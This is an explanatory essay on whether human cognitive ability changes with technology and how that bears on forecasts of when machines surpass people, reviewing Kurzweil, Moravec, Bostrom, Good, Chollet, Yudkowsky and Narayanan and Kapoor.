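# Does human cognition evolve independently of technology, and what does the answer mean for forecasts of machine intelligence?

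## What it means for human minds to evolve independently of technology

Human cognition is the mental work people do, such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning, calculating and using language. Psychologists, anthropologists and geneticists have long asked how far technology shapes it. The answer also matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). In most of their forecasts they compare machines with people, so they have to assume something about what people will be able to do by the time machines catch up. They usually assume, though they rarely say so, that people will be able to do what they can do now.

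Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, contains a typical chart of AI progress. It follows the best AI system of each year from 2012 to 2025 on eleven tests, from recognising images to fixing software. The machine curves climb, and many of them reach or pass a level line labelled "Human baseline". The Index team expresses each machine score as a percentage of the human score on the same test, so that the human score is always 100 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests whether an AI agent can operate a computer, Stanford HAI's figures show that the best system in 2025 completed 66.3 per cent of the tasks and people about 72 per cent, which puts the system at roughly 92 per cent of the human baseline.

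This scaling keeps the human line flat whatever humans do, which does little harm in a record of past results. In a forecast, the flat line implies that human ability will not change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a well-known forecast of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it as machine intelligence rising past the level of one human, then past the level of all human civilisation, and on to "strong superintelligence". Bostrom's human level represents a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids that developed countries had at the time, and it stays fixed as machine intelligence rises. Bostrom has also written that human brain power "is not an eternally fixed constant", so the flat line is presumably a simplification.

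For the line to be flat, the forecaster must mean the same ability and the same people throughout. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that human intelligence is better treated as a probability distribution than as a single point, so a machine that outscores the average test-taker may still be well short of the best. Schooling, nutrition and health must not change the ability either. The independence assumption is the further condition that technology must not change it, at least for as long as the forecast runs. Better schools could make the line slope even if this assumption holds. The line could also stay flat when the assumption fails, if a new tool strengthens one skill and weakens another by about as much.

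### Four senses of human cognition

People who argue about the independence assumption often have different things in mind when they speak of human cognition. Four senses are worth keeping apart:

- *Inherited capacity* is the part of cognitive ability that depends on genes and changes only over generations.
- *Unaided ability* is what a person can do without tools, after upbringing, schooling and practice.
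- *Tool-using ability* is what a person can do with the technology available at the time.
- *Collective ability* is what a group or society can do with its shared knowledge, institutions and tools.

Arithmetic, before and after written numerals and calculators, comes out differently in each.

Humans and many other animals can tell apart sets of up to about three things exactly and compare larger sets roughly, according to research summarised in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026). At a glance, twenty dots look like more than ten but the same as nineteen. Not all humans can judge large numbers exactly, and according to *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication*, this ability appears to rely on having a counting system in one's language. People therefore seem to inherit only a rough sense of quantity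 and the ability to learn to count, and the invention of the calculator did not change what children are born with.

People's unaided abilities show what they have learned. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no word for any exact number, not even "one". Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, asked 14 Pirahã adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread on a table. With the spools in view and the balloons placed alongside, they got 54 of 56 trials right. They got 24 of 56 right when the experimenter hid the spools behind a folder, and 12 of 36 when the experimenter dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup. So the Pirahã could see that an exact match mattered, but they lacked a way to hold an exact number in memory. An earlier study by Peter Gordon had found mistakes even when the objects were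 in view, which Frank and colleagues attributed to his testing people with batteries on an uneven surface.

These are small samples, but other evidence points the same way. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports that English speakers perform like the Pirahã when the experimenter stops them from counting. The Awetý, another Amazonian people, have twenty number expressions, and da Silva Sinha and colleagues found that twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on non-verbal number tasks. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues also describe work among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose language can express numbers well beyond 40 but some of whom count only to about 20. On harder tasks, those people seemed to switch from exact matching to estimating once the quantity exceeded their own highest count. This comparison is the most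 informative because it is between speakers of the same language who differ mainly in how far they have learned to count.

Number words make the boundary between unaided and tool-using ability a little awkward, because they are an invention that needs no equipment. *Understanding numbers as cognitive technology* notes that some technology "resides only within the mind". A workable rule is that unaided ability includes anything a person has learned and carries in the head, such as number words and the multiplication table. Tool-using ability relies on something outside the head, such as paper, a calculator or an AI system. Unaided ability therefore already includes a good deal of old technology.

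Few adults can multiply 347 by 268 in their heads. With written numerals, a twelve-year-old can break the problem into 347 × 8, 347 × 60 and 347 × 200, write down 2,776, 20,820 and 69,400, and add them to get 92,996, without having to remember the intermediate results. With a calculator, the problem takes seconds and requires no knowledge of multiplication tables. People's ability to think with tools has risen enormously, and Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, judged that computing and information technology had produced the most dramatic advances in people's ability to process information. Unaided ability might have fallen over the same period, because handing a mental task to an external aid, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, also removes the practice of doing it unaided.

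Collective ability can grow even when nobody's arithmetic improves. In the seventeenth century, a few people worked out tables of logarithms, printers copied them, and navigators and astronomers who could never have computed the tables used them for some three hundred years. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* describes two general ways to strengthen a collective intelligence, adding more minds and organising them better, and neither requires any single mind to change.

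### Three ways a mind can change

Genetic selection is the slowest way for human minds to change. People who carry certain gene variants leave more surviving children, and over many generations those variants become common. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, Högberg (2026) disputes the popular notion of a fixed "Stone Age brain", citing Marlize Lombard's genetic and archaeological research on attention. On her account, certain capacities for attention may have developed strongly from around 160,000 years ago and reached the modern range by about 100,000 years ago. Inferring attention from old bows and DNA takes many steps, but if she is right, the brain did change along with its tools, over something like 2,000 generations. Deliberate genetic enhancement could be faster, though *Superintelligence 6* notes that the time people take to mature would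 still limit it.

Genes and learned practices can also drive each other's evolution, a process known as gene–culture coevolution. Bender (2020), in *What Early Sapiens Cognition Can Teach Us*, gives the example of language. A mutation that helps with language is of little use to someone whose companions do not talk, but if some form of language was already in use, selection could have spread the mutation.

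Individual development, meaning the changes that growing up, schooling and practice make in one person, is much quicker. It takes from a few weeks for a narrow skill to about twenty years for a full education. Learning to read rewires the individual brain, as Bender notes, by putting existing areas of the cortex to a new use. None of this passes to the next generation through the genes, so the children of literate parents still have to learn to read. For forecasts, this means that a change in how children grow up takes decades to spread through the adult population, while a change in what adults practise could show up within a year or two.

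Cultural learning is the copying, teaching and improving of what other people already know. Each generation keeps the last one's inventions and adds to them, which anthropologists call the ratchet effect. A person can learn a trick in an afternoon, and a useful device can spread through a country in a decade or two, as the pocket calculator did from the 1970s, but building a whole body of knowledge may take centuries. The Pano languages of Amazonia traditionally had established number words for little more than "one" and "two", but speakers have recently added more without any genetic change. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that they have borrowed many Spanish numerals and coined expressions of their own as economic pressure and contact with outsiders have increased.

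Natural selection changes the cognitive capacities people inherit, and development changes what they can do without tools. Cultural learning supplies both lessons and tools, so it changes what people can do with or without them, but not their genes. It does this fast enough to matter over the period an ordinary forecast covers.

### The independence assumption, strong and weak

The strong form of the independence assumption holds that technology has no effect on human cognition. The weak form allows that technology affects cognition, but holds that the effects are too slow or too small to matter within the forecast period.

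The strong form of the claim is hard to defend in any of the four senses. It fails by definition for tool-using ability, and almost as directly for collective ability. The Tsimane' results count against it for unaided ability, if number words are a technology. For inherited capacity, gene–culture coevolution contradicts it over long enough periods. However, few forecasters need a claim that strong.

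The weak form needs a standard for what "matters". A natural one is the crossing date, when a forecast has machine performance passing the human baseline. If people's abilities drift during the forecast, this date moves, and the weak form holds when it moves by less than the forecast's own margin of error. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a clear example. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year on current trends. The AI estimate combines a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running AI models with a 2.5-fold gain in the computing power available to run them. At 4 per cent a year, human effort would rise by about half in a decade, which is negligible compared with the estimated growth in AI effort.

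MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many extra human researchers it would take to make the same contribution without advanced AI. The help AI gives human scientists therefore seems to count as AI effort. Their line for human effort is close to a line for people working without AI, so measuring how fast scientists with AI are improving would require a different one.

The length of a forecast also matters, because an assumption about people that is safe over five years can be doubtful over forty. Over five years, genetic change is irrelevant and hardly anyone both starts and finishes their education. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of a "singularity" by 2045 covers forty years, long enough for a child born at the start to be a mid-career engineer by the end.

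### One-way and two-way coupling

The assumption could fail in two ways. To describe them, let *H* be human ability, in whichever sense the forecaster has chosen, and let *M* be machine ability. Their rates of change are dH/dt and dM/dt.

| Case | Human ability | Machine ability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong independence | dH/dt = g(H) | dM/dt = f(M) or f(M, H) |
| One-way coupling | dH/dt = g(H, M) | dM/dt = f(M) |
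| Two-way coupling | dH/dt = g(H, M) | dM/dt = f(M, H) |

Under one-way coupling, technology changes people, but people's abilities do not change the pace of technology. Calculators, for example, may have changed how well people do mental arithmetic, but mental arithmetic had little effect on the next generation of chips. A forecaster can then work out the machine curve first and adjust the human curve afterwards. Under two-way coupling, better tools make engineers more productive, and those engineers build better tools. The forecaster then has to solve for both curves together, and an error in the human curve also causes an error in the machine curve. As the first row of the table shows, a forecaster can believe that human researchers drive machine progress and still assume independence, provided the machines do not change the researchers.

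Minds and technology can also influence each other's development so weakly that the effect is negligible. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes finding things on the internet 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, or a couple of minutes a day. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The effect becomes noticeable only if the tool takes over a large share of the work of improving it.

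If that process goes far enough, people no longer take part in it. Bostrom uses "crossover" (a different event from the crossing date) for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. After that point, *H* has less and less effect on the machine curve. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" of rapid, self-reinforcing growth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers about a version of this argument, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, similar to the results of earlier surveys going back to 2016.

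### Where the main views part

There are three main views on how human minds change. One is that they change too slowly to affect a forecast that covers years or a few decades. Another is that people and their tools advance together, so the level machines have to pass rises as the technology improves. The third is that technology changes what people can do without it, strengthening some unaided skills and weakening others.

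Part of the disagreement is factual, including how fast human genes respond to technology, if at all. Average intelligence-test scores rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but researchers disagree about whether unaided reasoning improved with them. Other open questions are which skills people keep once they hand work to AI systems, whether machine progress still depends on what human researchers can do, and whether a person working with AI does better than the AI alone. Stanford HAI notes that most widely used benchmarks test AI systems without human involvement, so the standard charts are of little help with that last question.

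The rest of the disagreement is about what to measure. Two forecasters who agree on all those facts could still draw different lines for human performance, because one measures a person working alone and the other measures a person with the best tools of the day.

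## The view that human minds change too slowly to matter

The argument for drawing human ability as a flat line is that natural selection changes brains over thousands of generations, while engineers change machines from one year to the next. If the human brain will not change noticeably during the forecast period, the forecaster can ignore its evolution. This is the weak form of the independence assumption, applied to inherited capacity.

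The roboticist Hans Moravec stated this view early and bluntly in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He wrote that people evolve through DNA, sex and death, while machines evolve through language, culture, science and technology, which is so much faster that "our biology seems to stand still in comparison". The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same comparison in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014). He said that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. Both men say openly that inherited human capacity is nearly constant.

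The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge offered a reason for the difference in speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

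### Holding the slow process fixed

Scientists and engineers routinely ignore slow processes. Road maps leave out continental drift, which is a few centimetres a year, because new roads will make the map out of date long before the drift does.

Suppose human ability grows at a steady rate *h*, machine ability at a steady rate *m*, and people start ahead by a factor *R*. Machines then catch up after ln *R* / (*m* − *h*) years. A forecaster who treats human ability as fixed gets ln *R* / *m*, which is too early by a fraction of roughly *h*/*m* when *h* is much smaller than *m*. If machines improve a thousand times as fast as people, a forecast of 40 years is about two weeks too short. If they improve only twice as fast, the correct forecast is 80 years.

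The brain evolves extremely slowly compared with the growth of computing. Moravec (1998) estimated in *Power and Presence* that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had grown during human evolution. On that estimate, a 40-year forecast that treats the brain as fixed ignores a change equivalent to about two minutes of growth in computing.

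Estimates by the inventor Ray Kurzweil lead to nearly the same answer. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that the brains of the most advanced mammals grew by about one cubic inch every 100,000 years, while computing capacity was doubling roughly every year. A cubic inch is about 1 per cent of a human brain, so the brain would grow by 0.0004 per cent over 40 years. A machine that doubles its capacity yearly would grow by the same percentage in about three minutes.

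Brain volume is a crude measure of ability, as Kurzweil acknowledged, and selection may have worked faster in recent millennia than over the long run. But even if inherited capacity were rising a thousand times as fast as brain volume did, the crossing date would move by only slightly more than two days.

People might also try to speed up their own cognitive growth with implants or drugs. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued that even with a direct connection to a computer, the cognitive capacity of a human brain "is bounded and cannot explode". In a brain with artificial parts, the growth would happen in those parts. Assuming that human ability has a limit is weaker than assuming that it stays constant, but the effect on a forecast is much the same. If people could at most double their ability, and machines kept doubling theirs every year, machines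 would overtake people at most one year later than if human ability stayed constant.

### Kurzweil's comparison of brains and computers

Kurzweil's comparison is the best-known attempt to derive dates from this contrast. He starts by estimating the brain's computing capacity. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes a hundred trillion connections all computing at once, for a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, or 200 per connection. By 2005 he was using half that total, 10¹⁶.

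According to Kurzweil's *Merging of Mind and Machine* in Scientific American, the computer speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Kurzweil attributed the shrinking doubling time to investment, since people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

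Combining the two gives the crossing date for hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil calculates that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and that one cent will buy the same around 2037. That is a 100,000-fold fall in price in 14 years, or a halving about every ten months. Since hardware alone does not make a mind, he also forecast good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and machines that could pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) by the end of that decade.

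Kurzweil bases his later date of 2045 on a comparison between machines and the whole human race. He multiplies 10¹⁶ calculations per second by ten billion people to get 10²⁶. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world was already spending more than $100 billion a year on computing. At $100 billion a year, each year's purchases would add 10²⁵, a tenth of the human total. AI Impacts concludes that the 2045 date comes largely from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would seriously disrupt society.

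In all these calculations, the figure for the brain is the same in 2005, 2023 and 2037. Kurzweil writes that "biological intelligence is effectively of fixed capacity". He allows that the brain can reorganise itself more than scientists used to think, but he regards its architecture as profoundly limited, with room in each skull for only about a hundred trillion connections. So he holds constant the processing power of an unmodified brain, which is closest to inherited capacity and is a poor guide to what a person has learned to do with that brain. But he also predicts, in a remark that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

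The weakest number in the comparison is Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which makes about ten million detections of edges and movement per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴, a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure.

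Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his low estimate of the brain's processing power. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷. He concluded that the fastest supercomputers would match the brain as early as 2004 or as late as 2024, depending on the estimate and on how quickly computers improved.

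When a forecast could be off by twenty years, a correction of a few minutes doesn't matter. The forecasts have also gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the brain's evolution. In his 1976 essay, Moravec supposed that machines able to think as well as people could appear within ten years, and that pocket-calculator versions could follow 15 years later. By 1998 he was explaining why they had not. Computers had become much cheaper, but funding for each AI project had fallen just as fast, so a typical AI program ran on about the same computing power from 1960 to 1990. The weak form of the assumption therefore holds easily for inherited capacity.

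### Which human ability the other forecasts hold constant

Kurzweil and Moravec treat the brain as hardware and compare machines with it. The other classic texts compare machines with what people can do, and are less explicit about whether human abilities change.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is the oldest of these. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the explosion follows from the definition, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good tacitly assumes that people will stay as they are, and he seems to compare the machine with what the cleverest individual can do unaided.

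Good did think that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and computers working closely together would probably perform the best intellectual feats. He recalled that in 1946 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested using an electronic computer as "rough paper", and Good thought a chess player could already do so quite effectively.

Good's argument can still hold if people change somewhat, because it requires only that machines improve machine design faster than people improve themselves. A bigger difficulty is that he compares the machine with a single person. Bostrom noted in 1998 that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new chip, and those engineers had computers. A machine that outdoes any one person may still fall short of such a team, in which case meeting Good's definition would not start the explosion. A defender could reply that whoever can build one ultraintelligent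 machine can build 400, but that would take time if the first one is as expensive as Good expected.

Bostrom made a similar comparison in 1998, when he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and expressly excluded companies and the scientific community. He again assumed, without saying so, that human ability stays constant, and his standard was what an individual can do unaided. The human level in his 2014 book is also fixed but includes technological aids, and people's ability with tools is much harder to treat as constant than their brains.

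Vinge treats human intelligence as fixed only when it has no help from tools or biological enhancement. He lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise, and two of them work through people: connections between computers and users so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the natural intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building artificial intelligence from nothing, because in people the hardest development problems "have already been solved". He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

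The systems biologist Pavel Kraikivski illustrated the independence assumption with a graph in *Seeding the Singularity for A.I.* (2019). It shows artificial intelligence reaching human capacity and then growing explosively, "developing and evolving independently of humans" in the words of the caption. The graph illustrates a hypothesis and gives no evidence for it. Kraikivski proposed testing whether programs that learn, acquire new skills and copy themselves could grow in intelligence without human help, starting from about the level of bacteria. The caption also concerns only whether AI depends on humans, and machines that no longer need people could still change what people are able to do.

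### Where the argument from speed fails

The calculation in minutes is correct only if the forecast compares machines with the quantity that changes slowly. Most forecasts predict when machines will outperform people at a job or a test, not when a computer will match a brain's processing power, and people's performance at jobs and tests also depends on their schooling, tools and colleagues. A forecaster therefore can't justify a flat line for people's test scores by showing that the brain is constant.

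The mismatch is largest when the standard is society as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion by systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". Kurzweil gets his figure for the human race by multiplying one brain by ten billion, so it would be the same whether those people had universities and the internet or lived in scattered bands of hunters. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and he makes this a central objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

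Economic history gives a rough idea of how fast collective ability can change. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Inherited capacity can hardly have accelerated like that. Hutter also puts the doubling time of computing power at 18 months, so it grows only ten times as fast as the economy. If output is a fair proxy for collective ability, a 40-year forecast that holds society fixed is more than four years too early. Output is a loose measure, and computers produce some of the growth, but the correction is now years instead of minutes.

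The argument also fails if cultural change counts, as Hawking's own work shows. In his 1996 lecture *Life in the Universe*, he compared how fast genes and books accumulate information. Quartz's *Stephen Hawking argued that humans evolve through books and not just biology* quotes his estimate that human biological evolution runs at "about a bit a year", while 50,000 new English-language books a year contain about 100 billion bits. He said most of that is garbage, but useful information could still accumulate millions of times faster than through DNA, if not billions. He also expected genetic change to speed up. IEET's *Self-Designed Evolution* reproduces a passage in which he says there is "no time to wait for Darwinian evolution" and predicts that people will rewrite their own DNA. His 2014 remark about slow biological evolution leaves out both cultural change and deliberate changes to DNA.

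Defenders of the flat line can reasonably reply that culture still has to fit into individual heads. Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. That limit looks generous, since reaching it would take about one statement every two and a half minutes of waking life for 70 years, and publishing more books would not raise it. This is a fair reason to expect a ceiling on how much one person can know unaided. But people can still choose what to learn within that ceiling, and it does not limit what they can look up, compute or divide among themselves.

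Moravec's essay has the same gap. He credits machines with the fast process of language, culture, science and technology, but people began that process and still take part in it. Earlier in the essay he says that it lets civilisation develop new capabilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution could. He expected machines to pull ahead eventually because human bodies and brains could not keep up with them. He may be right, but his prediction depends on how much people can gain from the fast process, and the slow evolution of their genes does not settle that.

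## The view that people and their tools advance together

A number of philosophers and AI researchers hold that most of what people can do comes from their tools and institutions. If so, the slow evolution of the brain hardly matters to a forecast. They would compare machines with people who have the technology available at the time. The human baseline is then what people can do with tools, or what a whole society can do collectively, and either one rises as technology improves. AI is itself one of the tools, so progress in AI raises the human baseline as well as the ability of machines.

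### The extended mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be a literal part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen by pressing a button, including the time to choose the button. They often press it just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers also imagined a player with a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer does. They expected most people to call the implant's work thinking, and saw no good reason not to call the same operation thinking when it happens on a screen.

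Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. They count a tool's contents as beliefs only if the person constantly relies on the tool, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts them. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people.

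Many philosophers do not accept this conclusion. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of *embedded* cognition, a rival position, deny that anything in a person's surroundings is literally part of the mind. Brie Gertler also rejects the proposal, and argues that the dispute is about more than words because the edge of the mind marks the edge of the self.

Whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind matters much less for a forecast. He gets to the museum either way, and a chart of what people achieve with their tools looks the same. Clark and Chalmers do give a reason to distrust tests of people without tools, since such tests remove part of the system that normally does the work. But they give no reason to think that a person with a tool improves as fast as the tool does, or that a person with a machine will outperform the machine alone. Their conditions for counting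 a tool as part of the mind also fit AI assistants awkwardly, because the user who best meets them accepts every answer without checking and contributes the least.

Clark and Chalmers wrote mainly about one person and that person's aids. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts their work with research on distributed cognition, which studies how mental work is divided among people, artefacts and established practices. The arguments most directly relevant to forecasts also concern groups and societies.

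### Civilisation as the problem-solver

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made the best-known of these arguments in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His target was I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. His argument runs as follows:

1. A brain solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
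2. Most of that system's ability lies outside brains, in books, mathematics, computers and science.
3. Civilisation already uses these tools to make better tools, so it has been improving itself for a long time.
4. This self-improvement has produced roughly linear progress, because whenever one part of the system improves, other parts hold it back.
5. An AI with a better "brain" will therefore add to the process without running away from it.

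To support the first two steps, Chollet describes a person of great potential born 10,000 years ago. That person would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. For the fourth step, he says physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He adds that as knowledge accumulates, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

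Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the essay almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main counterexample to the claim about civilisation comes from the board game Go. Generations of players had built up a large body of knowledge that nobody could have reinvented alone. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with none of that knowledge and surpassed it in three days of playing against itself. So a single agent can sometimes get much further on a problem than civilisation has with great effort. Yudkowsky says Chollet needs to explain why designing AI should be different from playing Go.

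One possible explanation is that a Go program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, while many other problems require slow and expensive trials in the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) points out that self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but needed more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On that view, self-driving took two decades because the programs learned inefficiently, and later programs may learn faster. AI research seems to fall between Go and driving. A computer can check most of the results, but the larger experiments take a lot of time and computing power.

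Yudkowsky also questions how well people combine their abilities. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, guided by four strong players. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of speech as a link between brains. One game against a crowd that voted on its moves is weak evidence about collective ability, since a good laboratory divides its work far better. His stronger point is that even if human intelligence lies mostly in external tools, an AI could have its own tools on board, with a much faster connection to them than people have to books and screens. Chollet's second step explains where human ability comes from, but it doesn't show that the tools need human users.

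Chollet also claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but can't run new physical experiments. He guesses that this might speed up progress by a factor of 50, while computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. These numbers are only intuitions, but it is hard to believe that the faster researchers would make no difference.

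The claim of linear progress is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Yudkowsky notes that the world economy has grown exponentially, though he broadly accepts that recent science has not sped up, which he blames on bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but disagreed with him on this point. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to produce more. Quantum physics, for example, helped engineers build better computers, and physicists then used computer simulations to do more physics.

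If Barak is right, Chollet can still be right that civilisation improves itself, but this no longer rules out an intelligence explosion. It becomes a reason to think that collective ability is rising, perhaps ever faster, and should not be drawn as a flat line.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, as electricity did. Part of their case concerns what people will be able to do in the meantime, under the heading "Human ability is not constrained by biology". They object to a familiar kind of chart that ranks species, and then machines, along a single scale of intelligence. Their own argument has four premises and a conclusion:

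1. What matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment.
2. People owe their power to knowledge and technology, since human biology has barely changed since ancestral times.
3. People can use new tools, including AI, to extend their own abilities.
4. Few real-world tasks depend on abilities, such as raw speed, in which people are hopelessly outclassed.
5. There is therefore no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI.

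*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Jebari and Lundborg say that individual cognitive capacity has changed little.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions such as chess, where they say a person teamed with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. When a real job demands superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. They also make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

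The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replies that some comparisons of intelligence are clear even when others are not. It borrows from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which parodied the standard arguments against superintelligence by using them to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one goes by height, weight or volume, and one could even argue that a person standing on a train is larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

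The joke works against the claim that nobody can rank intelligence, but less well against the claim about power, because Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that machines will be far more intelligent than an unaided person and still say that people will have the machines. The more useful part of the comparison is the person on the train, who always makes the pair taller than the train alone but never adds more than about six feet, however tall the train gets.

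The same difficulty affects the conclusion about people working with AI. If everything an AI achieves also counts as an achievement of the people using it, no result could show the AI to be ahead. In chess the conclusion is still true, but only because the person can copy the program's moves. The speed of chess does not make it a special case. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods did, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Biologists and mathematicians can use those results, so their power has grown, but the machines did the hard part of the thinking.

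The AI Futures Project also objects that no field has a fixed human level. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the best were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. Since human records keep rising as tools and methods improve, the project sees no reason to think the current record is close to the limit of what is possible.

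The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that rising human performance is central to their thesis. They had said that people were near the limit that chance sets on forecasting, but they had not meant that this limit was fixed. Better polling data, for instance, would make better forecasts possible. Advances in AI can also improve both human and machine performance. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so a trained team with simple software can extract nearly everything the data contain.

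Both camps reject the assumption that human ability stays constant as AI improves. They disagree about whether people's gains from AI will keep up with AI's own gains, which depends on how much people still contribute once the AI is very good.

### Earlier leaps as new forms of organisation

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers in a Google team that studies the nature of intelligence, reach a similar view from history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They share Chollet's premise that human intelligence is already collective, and say it is therefore unclear what a machine at "human scale" would be. They also argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit without upgrading individual brains. Language set off the ratchet effect, and writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could plan over longer periods than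 any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, but the system worked anyway.

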